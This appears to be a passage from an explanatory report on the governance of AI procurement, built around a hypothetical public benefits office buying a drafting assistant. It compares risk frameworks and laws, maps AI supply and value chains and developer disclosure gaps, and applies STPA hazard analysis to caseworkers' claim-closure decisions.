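| US AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary) | An organisation's management of AI risk | Partly: third-party software, data and related legal risks | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Records of risks, tests and decisions | The organisation, with outside assessors if it chooses | The organisation applies its own risk tolerance |
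| ISO/IEC 42005 (voluntary) | An AI system's effects on people and society | Partly: the origin of data and models | Yes | Yes, as one topic | A written impact assessment | The organisation | The organisation decides what to change |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (binding from December 2027) | The system, and a public body's use of it | Partly: the origin and quality of data | Yes | Little: serious environmental harm counts as a reportable incident | Technical documents from the provider; a rights assessment from the public body | Mostly the provider and user, under supervision by authorities | Authorities can order changes or withdrawal; fines for many breaches |
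| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (binding) | The model and, for the most powerful, systemic risk | Partly: a public summary of training content | Yes, for systemic risk | Partly: energy consumption | Model documents; tests for systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | The Commission can demand changes, restrict the model or fine the developer |
| HUDERIA (voluntary) | Effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Partly: how developers designed the system | Yes | Mainly through people's rights | Risk analysis, consultation and harm ratings | Whoever a government appoints | A plan to prevent, reduce or remedy the harm |
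| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (binding on federal departments) | An automated decision system | Partly: the source of the data | Yes | Only the effects of the decision | A scored questionnaire, which the department publishes | The department, with peer review at higher levels | Stricter controls and more senior approval |
| State frontier laws (binding) | Catastrophic risk from the most capable models | No | Yes, in a catastrophe | No, unless a catastrophe damages it | Published frameworks and incident reports | State officials; independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Fines for breaches of the law |

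All seven frameworks cover non-users in some form. Their coverage of suppliers is much weaker, because they nearly always use "supplier" to mean a source of software or data. None requires the buyer of an AI system to find out who labelled the data or what those workers earned.

### Taking the benefits office through one framework

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the US framework into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage, each with numbered items. An organisation can select the items it needs rather than treat them as a checklist. The office could work through the main items in a few weeks.

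Under "govern", the buyer lists the laws that apply, names a senior manager who is accountable for the assistant, and plans what caseworkers will do if the supplier's service fails. It also has to decide how to retire the assistant safely, which buyers easily forget.

Under "map", the office records the assistant's purpose and its possible effects on individuals, communities, society and the planet. It can list claimants, caseworkers and the town beside the data centre among those affected. It must then estimate how likely and how large each effect is, using past experience, incident reports and comments from outsiders. The office has years of appeal records to draw on for claimants, but it has no evidence about the town because it doesn't know which town it is.

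The "measure" items are most useful inside the office. One requires evidence of performance in conditions similar to actual use. The office could plant known errors in 200 drafts, pass them to caseworkers on an ordinary day with the ordinary target, and count how many they catch. If they catch 95%, and each of the 200,000 wrong answers a year ends up in a draft, about 10,000 would still reach claimants. NIST leaves risk tolerance to the organisation, so the office decides whether 10,000 is too many, and it could set its limit at 15,000.

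Item 2.12 of the same function covers the environmental impact of "AI model training and management activities". An explanatory page on myctrl.tools, an outside website, explains this as the energy use, water use and greenhouse gas emissions of training and operation. It doesn't list chip manufacture, or noise and fumes from backup generators. If the supplier won't release its energy figures, the office can record that it could not measure the impact, since another item requires it to document the risks it "will not – or cannot" measure. Recording this is honest and better than leaving the item blank, but it means the office can follow the framework without learning how the system affects the town.

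The supply-chain items are even narrower. They concern risks from third-party software and data, including infringement of another party's intellectual property "or other rights". An assessor could interpret "other rights" to include a data labeller's right to fair pay, but one short of time would check only the software licence. The office also has discretion over consulting affected communities, which it does "as necessary" according to its own risk tolerance.

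The framework is therefore a good way to organise the office's inquiry into its own letters and caseworkers. For anything outside the office, it provides only headings, so the assessor has to write the questions and needs the power to get them answered.

### Narrow and wide legal duties

Legislators could close these gaps by requiring every developer or buyer to assess all the harms to which its system contributes. One objection is that such a vague duty would be hard to enforce. Proving that a company assessed its effect on society badly is much harder than checking whether it reported an incident within 15 days. Companies may also respond with long documents that commit them to nothing.

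Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly gave the EU more time. The missing standards partly support this complaint. If specialists could not agree in three years on how to meet the Act's existing technical requirements, agreeing on how to assess environmental justice would take even longer. But poor planning could also explain the delay, and the delay doesn't show that the duties themselves are wrong.

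Narrow duties also make clear who must act. NIST's framework gives everyone involved a share of responsibility for trustworthy AI. That is a reasonable ideal, but it is of little use to a claimant looking for someone to hold accountable. Developers cannot foresee every use, so a law that made them answer for caseworkers' daily targets would give the duty to the party least able to carry it out.

The argument for broad duties starts from how accidents happen. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) responded to the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts wrote ahead of a summit in Paris. Like Coldicutt, Dobbe treats safety as a property of the whole system, and objects that the experts focused on technical remedies while acknowledging that technical tests often miss hazards. They also listed risks without explaining how they chose them. A narrow law has the same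 weakness, because harms its drafters did not list may go unexamined. In system safety engineering, the tradition Dobbe draws on, managers' attitudes and the licensing of key staff are as much a part of the analysis as the software.

Dobbe makes a strong case for wide investigation, but this does not mean that one organisation should be legally liable for everything an investigation finds, or that a court could enforce such a duty. Several narrow laws can also leave gaps, although supporters of narrow duties tend to assume that together they will cover everything. With energy data, for example, the developer has the figure and a regulator may request it, but a buyer who wants to compare two suppliers never sees it.

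A duty to disclose particular facts would avoid much of this conflict. A law could require suppliers to tell their customers how much energy each query uses, where their data centres are and the names of their labelling contractors. Suppliers already have most of these facts or can get them, and an official could check each one. Buyers and researchers could also use them to ask wider questions. Disclosure alone would not make anyone repair the harm, and suppliers would object that some of these facts are commercially sensitive.

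### Testing the claim that no framework covers everything

Coldicutt and colleagues examined governance frameworks in the European Union, the United States and China, and concluded that none fully addresses supply chain transparency, worker protection or environmental justice. In their chapter on regulation, they make the stronger claim that none addresses the review's concerns about supply chain transparency at all. The chapter is short and not meant as a thorough survey. It does not discuss ISO/IEC 42005, HUDERIA, the Canadian tool or the state frontier laws, so these can be used to test whether the conclusion holds more widely.

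Current laws and standards address some parts of the AI supply chain. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the US framework has a category for supply chain issues. Voluntary guidance from the US Department of Homeland Security also covers responsibility in the AI supply chain.

The weaker claim holds for every row of the table. The AI Act comes closest to covering worker protection. It treats tools for hiring and managing workers as high-risk and bans most emotion recognition at work. Both rules protect people on whom an employer uses AI, but neither covers the people who label data or moderate content for AI systems. Environmental justice concerns who bears environmental damage and whether they have a say in it. Several frameworks mention the environment, but a company could accurately report its total water use under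 any of them without disclosing that most of the water came from one dry county.

However, "fully" is a demanding standard, and a law about catastrophic misuse was not meant to regulate wages. Labour due-diligence laws and environmental permits cover some of what the AI-specific texts leave out. The finding therefore shows a gap in AI rules, and its size depends on how well those other laws work where suppliers operate.

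Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026), in *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI*, think global agreement is unlikely in the short term and expect purchasing requirements and industry standards to matter more. The benefits office has not yet signed its contract, so it can still require the seller to disclose the energy figures, the data centre locations and the names of the labelling contractors as a condition of the sale.

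## Tracing suppliers, resources and payments, and finding what is not disclosed

The benefits office has to know which company holds the energy figures or the names of labelling contractors before it can demand them. Its contract may name only the firm that sells the assistant. That firm probably rents the language model from a developer, which in turn rents computers from a cloud company and hires contractors to label data. Mapping these relationships helps the office work out whom to ask and notice people who are harmed but have not signed any contract.

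### Supply chains and value chains

*The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (Attard-Frost and Widder, 2024) distinguishes supply chains from value chains, two terms that regulators and researchers often use interchangeably. A supply chain runs one way, from producers to an end user. In AI, it might follow data from the people it describes to a data broker, a model developer, an application developer and finally a caseworker. A value chain includes those steps as well as the money, information and knowledge that flow back towards the suppliers. It can also include materials, such as the energy and water that run the model and the minerals and fuel used to make and move the hardware. Studies of AI supply chains often omit these materials because they concentrate on data.

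The return flows matter to the benefits office because each time a caseworker corrects a draft, the seller may receive information that it can use to improve a product it sells to other offices. A diagram that ended at the caseworker would omit these flows, and the office might never ask who owns the corrections or whether the seller also receives claimants' details.

The label matters less than what the map contains, since a map called a "supply chain" can still include return flows. Attard-Frost and Widder reviewed 67 sources, chosen to illustrate ethical concerns they had already listed. Their review shows the range of exchanges an AI system can involve, but it cannot show how common each harm is. They call for systematic methods of modelling AI value chains, and researchers are still organising the field. In *How Could AI Supply Chain Research Shape HCI Inquiries And Vice-Versa?*, Cha,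 Widder and colleagues (2026) proposed a conference meeting to discuss next steps such as a common research agenda. An assessor therefore has to put a procedure together from several sources.

### Drawing the map

The office can start from its own contract and work outwards:

1. List the actors, beginning with the seller, and ask each one whom it pays and who supplies it.
2. List what each actor puts in and what it gets back.
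3. Mark who receives money, from whom and for what.
4. Mark who bears costs, including people who receive nothing.
5. Mark who could change the arrangement, and how.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts actors into six roles: infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries such as data-labelling services, companies that offer the product to users, and the users and consumers. One company may fill several roles. The list has no separate role for the neighbours of a data centre, so the office has to add them. Attard-Frost and Widder list the resources as software, hardware, data, physical materials, money, knowledge, labour and governance (rules and oversight).

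The result for the benefits office might look like this. The entries are assumptions until the seller confirms them.

| Actor | Puts in | Gets back | Costs it may bear | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and chip companies | Minerals, chips | Payment | Accidents and pollution, which fall mostly on workers and neighbours | Working methods, choice of suppliers |
| Cloud company | Computers, electricity, cooling water | Rent from the developer or seller | Price rises, breakdowns | Sites, power sources, what it discloses |
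| People near the data centre | Land, water, room on the power grid | Perhaps jobs and tax revenue | Noise, fumes, water shortages | Little, except through planning objections and courts |
| Data workers and moderators | Labels, judgements | Wages | Stress, insecure work | Little alone, more through a union |
| People whose writing trained the model | Text | Usually nothing | Loss of income or privacy | Little, except through lawsuits |
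| Model developer | The model and its updates | Fees, perhaps usage records | Legal claims, damage to its reputation | The model, its contractors, the timing of updates |
| Seller of the assistant | Software, support | The office's payment, error reports | Faults that began with its suppliers | Choice of model, instructions to the model |
| Managers at the office | Public money, rules, case files | Faster letters | Complaints, dependence on the seller | Daily targets, contract terms, whether to buy |
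| Caseworkers | Queries, corrections, knowledge of the rules | Drafts | Extra checking, blame for errors | Whether to approve a draft |
| Claimants | Personal details, time spent on appeals | Letters and payments | Lost payments, loss of privacy | Whether to appeal |

Each gap in such a table suggests a question to ask. Claimants supply personal details but have no say in where those details go, so the office should ask the seller how it stores them and whether it reuses them. Caseworkers supply knowledge that may improve the seller's product, so the office could ask for a lower price in return or forbid the seller to reuse that knowledge.

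The last column can go out of date. Cha and colleagues give the example of farmers who install camera-based AI in their barns and then have to keep paying a subscription for the equipment. The office will similarly have the most bargaining power before it signs, because leaving will be expensive once it has connected the assistant to its case files and retrained 2,000 caseworkers.

The office also needs to know when to stop tracing suppliers. Thomas and colleagues report that Intel took more than four years to understand its supply chain, which had over 19,000 suppliers in 100 countries. A benefits office could not repeat that for one purchase. It can try to name the seller's direct suppliers and the companies those suppliers depend on most, then use the inclusion tests it applied to set its boundary to decide which others to investigate.

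### How responsibility slips between suppliers

Even a complete map of the supply chain doesn't show who will act when something goes wrong. Developers build software from modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022), interviews with 27 AI engineers and researchers suggest that modules encourage people to divide responsibility along with the work. Most of the engineers readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but they nearly always saw preventing it as the job of someone earlier or later in the chain.

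One engineer built a machine translation demonstration from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because others had made it. He expected whoever used his work next to know about bias, and said "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Another engineer compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment and cannot stop a customer from turning a pipe into a gun barrel. A technical lead who built virtual reality products for defence clients worked further down the chain, closer to the users, but was glad that programme managers kept him away from them.

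Companies' ethics procedures did not reliably supply the missing information. Teams sometimes left the paperwork to contractors. This included model cards, which are short documents about a model's uses and limits. One engineer filling in a privacy questionnaire found that some answers depended on IT staff outside the team.

Some engineers did intervene. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a tool for identifying individuals. Another disliked a client's request to track garment workers' movements and gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Engineers evidently had more influence than they tended to claim, but these interventions depended on individual conscience, which a buyer cannot count on.

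The interviews show how responsibility can lapse, but not how often. Widder and Nafus found participants partly through existing contacts and referrals, and 26 of the 27 were men. But the participants came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects, so the pattern is unlikely to reflect one employer's culture.

The same thing could easily happen around the benefits office. If a draft letter misstates a rule and a family loses its housing support, the developer may blame the seller's instructions to the model, the seller may blame the model, and both can point out that a caseworker approved the letter. For each serious harm on its list, the office should therefore get from each company the name of a person who must respond to a report and a deadline for the response.

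*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) argues that organisations deploying AI need information from further up the chain and a way to report problems to the supplier best placed to fix them. Some engineers would welcome such reports. One told Widder and Nafus that he wanted to know where people used his software and for what purpose.

Widder and Nafus describe three responses to the problem. Companies could keep the present division of work but state exactly who handles each part of the ethics documentation. They could strengthen the links between firms through contractual duties and customers who routinely question suppliers. Or developers could give up general-purpose modules and build each system with the people it affects, as one team did by meeting community health workers regularly for about two years to create a patient intake form. An office buying a ready-made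 assistant can realistically do only the second. Widder and Nafus concede that stronger links between firms do not guarantee that the people harmed will be heard, so the office should also give claimants' organisations a way to report faults.

### How market structure affects the remedy

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm. Recourse stops it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. In the housing example, the office might stop using the faulty drafts, restore the family's payments, compensate the family for rent arrears, and insist on tests before the next update. Each response must be technically and legally possible, and the parties must agree to it or be pressured into accepting it.

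Hopkins and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical example from hospitals. One company provides software that transcribes doctors' speech into patient records. Another provides a model that reads those records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update improves the transcription overall but makes it worse at some medical terms spoken in certain accents. The sepsis predictions become less accurate, and several hospitals drop the product. Its maker may not know that the transcription company exists.

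The available remedies depend on who owns what. Hopkins and colleagues compare three arrangements:

| Market | Recourse | Repair | Reparation | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm owns the whole chain, and competes with similar firms | Hard: the hospital cannot drop one part of the package | Technically easier, but the firm sets the priorities | Unlikely: the firm can hide the cause and blame the hospital | The firm can test updates by itself, but outsiders cannot check |
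| One firm owns all the models; the records company is independent | May mean giving up every model in the package | The records company can spot a harmful change and press for a fix | The firm has little incentive to offer it | Needs cooperation between companies |
| Many small firms compete | The hospital can switch sepsis products, but the new one may rely on the same transcription | Hard if the firms do not know about each other | Refunds are likely; lawsuits are simpler if the cause is known | Firms have reason to agree on shared standards |

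This argument applies economic theory to an invented case, and real markets mix the three arrangements. It still suggests that competition alone will not protect the benefits office. If three rival assistants run on the same model, switching sellers will not remove the model's faults. The office should find out which model each bidder uses before treating the bidders as alternatives.

The case also shows why a buyer needs notice of updates. If the seller tells the office about each change in advance and keeps the old version available for a month, caseworkers can compare the two on real questions. The office should record which version produced each letter, or nobody will be able to tell later which letters need correcting.

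### What developers disclose

Reuel and colleagues found that developers' release reports were far less detailed than independent evaluations, scoring 0.77 against 2.64 on a scale of 0 to 3. They also recorded which topics developers left out. Between July and October 2025, they gathered 186 release reports and 248 later sources, of which 211 came from outsiders, 17 came from developers writing about their own models, and 20 contained both kinds of result. A report scored 1 in a category for a vague statement, such as that the developer checks for a problem, and 2 for concrete results with too little detail about the method. For environmental and financial costs, a report could also score 1 by giving technical details, such as chip type and running time, from which a reader might estimate them.

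Much of the gap between the two averages comes from categories that developers left out, so the averages exaggerate the difference in quality. A developer's release report scored 0 for every category it omitted, whereas the independent sources were found by searching for evaluations on those topics. Release reports omitted a category in 873 of 1,302 cases (67%). When they covered one, they scored about 1.7 on average, calculated from the published averages. Independent evaluations were still more detailed.

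| Category | Release reports that left it out (of 186) | Independent results found |
|---|---|---|
| Labour of data workers and moderators | 171 | 0 |
| Privacy | 154 | 162 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 125 | 465 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 121 | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 109 | 154 |
| Financial costs | 100 | 164 |
| Sensitive content | 93 | 1,388 |

Only 8.06% of release reports mentioned labour. It is the worst case because the search found no independent evaluation of the labour behind any particular model. Outsiders can test a model for bias by asking it questions, but they can't use this method to find out who labelled its data.

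Average scores for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. The 2022 average covers only four models, and scores rose and fell between those quarters. A change in which companies were releasing models could explain part of the drop, but Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting tended to decline across successive models from the same company. They conclude that developers are able to report environmental impacts, since some used to, and that incentives have changed.

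In the ten interviews, one person at a company said the environment had become "a touchy subject", so firms avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said that companies often ran evaluations only to help sell the product, improve business results or comply with regulation. Others said that good methods for measuring many social effects do not exist, that staff are short, and that some cloud companies will not tell a developer where their data centres are. A developer that publishes no figure for water use may therefore be hiding it or may never have had one.

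These explanations are suggestive at best. Five of the ten people worked at companies, two at non-profit organisations, two at universities and one at a civil society group, and all were in Europe or North America. The researchers found them through professional contacts. The sample of models favours well-known ones. Some of the researchers had worked on models or evaluations in the study, though they applied the same scoring procedure to all of them. The scoring was fairly consistent, with two people who independently scored the same 390 items agreeing exactly on 85% of them. The figures describe only what companies published and exclude models released after the searches ended in October 2025.

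### What a buyer can do

If companies evaluate what helps them sell, buyers have some influence over what they evaluate. Widder and Nafus point out that customers for physical goods routinely question their suppliers, and suggest that AI customers ask whether people consented to the use of their data and whether the workers who labelled it received a proper wage. The benefits office could put these questions to every bidder:

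- Which company developed the model, which cloud company runs it, and at which sites?
- How much electricity and water does the service use, and who measured it?
- Which contractors label data and moderate content, and in which countries?
- Who may keep or reuse the caseworkers' corrections and the claimants' details?
- How much notice will the office receive before the model changes?
- Where an answer is missing, does the seller not know, has another company refused to tell it, or is it withholding the answer?

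The contract should turn the important answers into obligations. It can require the seller to report any change of model, cloud company or labelling contractor, to pass the same duty on to its own suppliers, and to let the office leave without penalty if the seller breaks these terms. Governments have used purchasing this way before. Brown describes a 2021 US executive order that aimed to limit federal purchases of critical software to products that met official security standards, including accurate records of where the code came from.

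Large suppliers may refuse. Hopkins and colleagues note that model providers can impose non-negotiable terms and disclaim responsibility, and that weak competition gives them little reason to offer better ones. One benefits office is a small customer, so several offices buying together would have a better chance. The seller may also accept terms that the developer supplying it would reject.

The office can also look for evidence that others have checked. Thomas and colleagues reviewed four methods that other industries use to control harm in their supply chains: impact assessment, reporting and auditing, certification, and pressure from investors. All four have a track record in those industries, but none is ready to apply to AI without changes.

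Impact assessment works best when the harm occurs in a particular place. Thomas and colleagues cite cases in which social impact assessments helped build joint initiatives with rural and indigenous communities affected by mining and construction. Digital products are harder to assess. As a warning, Thomas and colleagues mention the failings of Facebook's human rights assessment of its activities in Myanmar.

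A company can publish many reports that disclose little about the harms of its AI. Google published at least 17 reports on sustainability in 2021, yet Thomas and colleagues found that such reporting contained little about harm from developing AI. They also cite a study of Microsoft's reports that found very little about the specific harms its AI systems might cause.

Audits can fail even when companies take them seriously. Brown describes a 2021 Brazilian police investigation that found the refiner Chimet had been taking illegally mined gold from the land of the Kayapó people since 2015. Some of it may have ended up in phones, tablets and game consoles, although the technology companies had supplier codes of conduct and audit procedures. Apple told reporters that it had removed more than 150 smelters and refineries from its supply chain since 2009. Such removals show that checks sometimes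 work, but they happen after the damage is done. An office that receives an audit report should find out who paid for it, which sites the auditors visited and whether they spoke to workers in private.

Certification gives buyers a simple signal, as the Fairtrade label does for working conditions on farms. The closest equivalent for AI is Fairwork, a research project that scores online work platforms on how they treat workers. Thomas and colleagues warn that one good score can hide other harms, because a company could treat its workers well and still pollute heavily. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. A developer that moves to renewable power may need more batteries, and so more cobalt from dangerous mines. Certification also costs money, which may keep small suppliers out of the market.

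Investors can influence companies that ignore a single customer. But traditional investing on environmental and social criteria considers only problems that may affect a company's financial returns, and a dry well in a distant town may never affect them. Thomas and colleagues also cite a warning from Britain's financial regulator about loans tied to sustainability targets that were too easy to meet. A public pension fund that holds shares in the developer could still ask questions at a shareholders' meeting, and the office could suggest some.

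Most of these methods are voluntary, and Thomas and colleagues conclude that voluntary methods will not change companies that profit from bad practices unless governments add incentives and enforcement. Their article reviews existing research and does not measure how much harm each method prevents. The office should give more weight to a certificate or audit that covers the exact supplier and harm in question, and little weight to a general statement of good practice.

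### Recording what nobody has disclosed

Even a determined buyer will have to leave some cells in its table empty, and readers could mistake those for findings of no harm. Reuel and colleagues gave a score of 0 to reports that left a topic out. They would have given the same score to any report that admitted to having done no evaluation, but they found none. Their 0 therefore means that information is missing and does not measure the size of the harm.

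The office needs different words for different kinds of gap.

| Entry | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| None found | Someone looked for the effect with a suitable method and found none | Keep the evidence and state what the method could have missed |
| Estimated | The true figure is uncertain but probably lies in a stated range | Give the range, the method and the source |
| Withheld | The supplier has the fact and will not release it | Ask for it in the contract, or for confidential access |
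| Unknown to the supplier | Another company has the fact, or nobody recorded it | Have the supplier ask, and keep the reply |
| No sound method | Specialists do not know how to measure the effect well | Describe it in words and look for new research |
| Not asked | The office chose not to investigate | Give the reason from the boundary decision |

For each gap, the office should also record who asked whom and when, which people the missing fact concerns, and which decision it could change.

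Ranges prevent a common mistake with partial answers, which is to assume that the undisclosed part matches the disclosed part. Suppose the cloud company runs the assistant from five sites and discloses three, none of them in a dry region. The office should record "none of the three known sites; two sites unknown" rather than "no sites in dry regions", because between zero and two of the five could be in dry regions. Likewise, it should put "at least" before any total that leaves out an undisclosed site.

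The office should keep the full range for the two undisclosed sites until it learns more. Assuming that they resemble the others would be risky, because companies that keep quiet to avoid looking bad tend to withhold their worst figures. But the supplier may not know the locations, so the office cannot treat the worst case as fact either.

Gaps can also distort the choice between suppliers. Suppose one bidder admits that two of its five sites are in dry regions, and a rival gives no locations. If the office counted the rival's missing answer as zero sites in dry regions, it would reward the rival for withholding information. The office could announce in the tender that a withheld answer will earn the same points as the worst plausible one, with partial credit for a bidder that can show it asked its cloud company and was refused. This rule would apply only to the points, and the assessment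 itself would still record the rival's locations as unknown.

Companies sometimes publish missing information later. Reuel and colleagues found that environmental information about Google's Gemini 2.0 and a model from Mistral appeared about six to eighteen months after release. The office should therefore repeat its questions at least once a year, and whenever the seller changes the model.

Other gaps should delay the work. For example, the office should not connect the assistant to its case files until the seller can say which companies will receive claimants' personal details.

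## Finding hazards in the way people, organisations and software interact

Suppose the seller answers the benefits office's questions and the office connects the assistant to its case files. The assistant writes a short summary of each claim, which a caseworker reads before deciding whether to close the claim. The office's supplier map shows who provides each part of this arrangement, but not how the parts might combine to cut off a family that still qualifies for support. Safety engineers look for such combinations through hazard analysis, a structured search for conditions that lead to harm.

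### Accidents without a broken part

The older approach to safety combines the failure rates of separate components. If an alarm fails once in 100 emergencies and its backup also fails once in 100, both should fail together once in 10,000. Leveson and Thomas (2018) point out in the *STPA Handbook* that this calculation is valid only if the parts are independent and behave the same way together as alone. Neither condition holds in the benefits office, because caseworkers who find the assistant usually right will probably check it less.

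Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails because of faults in its design. A fault can cause the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, so a second copy of a program is a poor backup for the first.

Some accidents happen without any part failing. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs made the sensors produce false signals, which was normal behaviour, but the software requirements did not mention it. The programmers had started this part of the software early to spread the processor's workload, and it treated the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

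Leveson attributes accidents to inadequate control. A controller is any person, organisation or piece of software that acts on something to keep it within limits, and it needs feedback to know whether the action worked. By this definition, a pilot, a thermostat, a manager who sets targets and a regulator are all controllers. Broken parts can still cause accidents, but an analyst also looks for limits that no controller enforced and feedback that never arrived.

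In this account, a part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while safety depends on how the parts work together in a particular setting. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) follows Leveson in holding that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, aviation weather forecasts are often wrong, but pilots still fly safely because they also receive live measurements and train for sudden changes.

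A widely studied health-care algorithm in the United States selected patients for extra care by using their past medical costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients there spend less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, note that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but still missed the problem. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved it. Kroll and colleagues argue that benchmark scores, including those for fairness and safety, are properties of a component and cannot establish safety by themselves.

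### Naming losses and hazards

Leveson and Thomas turned this theory into a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It begins with losses, which are outcomes that the people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. The office, a claimants' organisation and the caseworkers' union might agree on three:

- L1: a claimant loses money they are entitled to, and perhaps their home
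- L2: a claimant falls into debt because the office overpaid them and wants the money back
- L3: a caseworker becomes ill from stress

The analysts then name the hazards, assuming the worst plausible conditions outside the system. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers cannot control the wind but can control whether radioactive material escapes. Similarly, the office can control whether it stops a payment by mistake but not whether the claimant has savings, so it should treat every mistaken stop as hazardous, even if the claimant has enough savings to cope.

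- H1: the office stops paying a claimant who still qualifies (L1)
- H2: the office keeps paying a claimant who no longer qualifies (L2)
- H3: caseworkers have more decisions to make than they have time to check (L1, L3)

"The assistant writes a wrong summary" does not belong on this list because it is a possible cause of H1. Analysts who started there would examine the assistant and might overlook other ways of stopping the same payment. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing at most seven to ten hazards and adding details later.

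The analysts turn each hazard into a safety constraint by reversing it. H1 becomes "the office must not stop paying a claimant who still qualifies". They should also add a constraint for when prevention fails, such as "if the office stops a payment wrongly, it must find out and restore the money before the next rent is due".

### Drawing the control structure

The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls whom, with those in authority at the top, instructions going down and feedback going up. This diagram shows decisions and the information behind them, unlike the map of the value chain, which shows money and resources. The benefits office's diagram might contain the following.

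| Controller | What it can do | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Set rules for the office; order it to stop using the assistant | Annual reports, complaints |
| Office leadership | Approve the assistant; set budgets and procedures | Monthly totals of claims closed |
| Team managers | Set daily targets for caseworkers | Claims closed per caseworker |
| Model developer | Change the model | Test scores, reports from the seller |
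| Seller | Change the assistant's instructions and display | Usage records, error reports |
| Caseworkers | Close, reopen or suspend a claim | The assistant's summary, and the full file if they open it |

Claimants come at the bottom because the office's decisions affect them directly. They can send documents, telephone or appeal, but they cannot give the office orders. The assistant's position depends on the office's rules. It only supplies information if caseworkers may ignore its summary, but it controls caseworkers if managers require them to follow its recommendations.

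An arrow on the diagram means only that a route exists, not that anyone obeys the instruction or reads the feedback. Even so, the diagram may expose problems before the analysis goes further. In this office, managers and leaders learn how many claims caseworkers close but not how many they close wrongly. A separate appeals team knows about the mistakes but has no route for reporting them to the caseworkers responsible.

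### Testing one decision in four ways

The analysts now ask how each action in the diagram could create a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities, which the office can apply to a caseworker's decision to close a claim.

| Possibility | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not take the action | A caseworker leaves a claim open after the claimant's income has risen above the limit | H2 |
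| The controller takes the action when it is unsafe | A caseworker closes the claim of someone who still qualifies | H1 |
| The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | A caseworker closes a claim before the scanning team has added a document that arrived on time | H1 |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | Does not apply to closing a claim, which happens in an instant | None |

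The last possibility applies to actions that continue over time. For example, a caseworker who suspends payments during an inquiry might leave the suspension in place for weeks after the claimant has proved their case.

Each entry has to state the actual circumstances that make the action unsafe. "A caseworker closes a claim in the belief that the file is complete" would be a poor entry, because it gives the caseworker's reason for the action and leaves out the fact that a document is still waiting. The analysts should look for reasons only after listing the unsafe actions.

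Analysts repeat the test for everyone else in the structure so that the analysis doesn't end with the caseworker, who is the easiest person to blame. For example, a manager might raise the daily target when caseworkers already lack time to read files, or the seller might change the summary's layout without warning.

### Finding a cause that model tests miss

Leveson and Thomas explain that a controller may act unsafely because it breaks down, follows a bad rule, receives an unsafe instruction from another controller or has a mistaken picture of the situation. They call this picture a process model, or a mental model when the controller is a person. The picture can be wrong because feedback was false, late or missing, or because the controller misread or ignored it.

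Suppose a claimant hands in proof of rent on the last permitted day. The scanning team has five working days to add the document to the file, and will do so on time. Overnight the assistant summarises the file and correctly reports that it contains no proof of rent. In the morning a caseworker reads the summary, applies the rule that a claim closes if proof is missing after the deadline, and closes the claim even though the claimant handed in the proof on time.

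A test of the model would not reveal this, because the tester would compare the summary with the file and mark the summary correct. If the office closed 100,000 claims a year and 2% had a decisive document in the scanning queue, it would wrongly close 2,000 claims a year even with a perfect model.

The analysts can trace the cause further back. Before the office bought the assistant, caseworkers opened the file and saw a front page listing documents waiting to be scanned. The assistant's summary replaced that page. Managers then raised the daily target because summaries save time, so caseworkers rarely opened the file. When the appeals team restored a payment, it told the claimant but not the caseworker, who went on trusting the summaries. The assistant, the scanning team and the caseworker all met the office's requirements.

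Harm can also occur when a correct decision is carried out badly. If a caseworker reopens the claim on the same day but the payment software runs only once a month, the family may still miss a rent payment.

The analysis produces requirements that someone can check. The main one here is that a caseworker must not close a claim while a document that arrived on time is waiting to be scanned. The office could meet it by scanning documents on the day they arrive, blocking closure in the software or showing the queue beside the summary. The office should state the requirement before choosing a solution, since the first idea may not be the best. Retraining the model would not help if it never received information about the queue.

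Dobbe's 2022 chapter offers a shorter check with four conditions. A controller needs a goal that includes safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe the situation and an adequate model of how it works. The caseworker in the example could act but could not observe the queue.

Dobbe applies the conditions to a benefits scandal in the Netherlands, where authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many families fell into debt and had to sell their homes or vehicles. The Dutch data protection agency found that officials had used a risk classification system. Dobbe argues that the system relied on illegitimate inputs, lacked safeguards and ignored what a false accusation would do to a family. A model of the process that included those effects could have led officials to require a proper way to challenge the verdict. Because Dobbe already knew the outcome,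 the case illustrates the method but does not show that analysts would have foreseen the scandal.

### Adapting the method to machine learning

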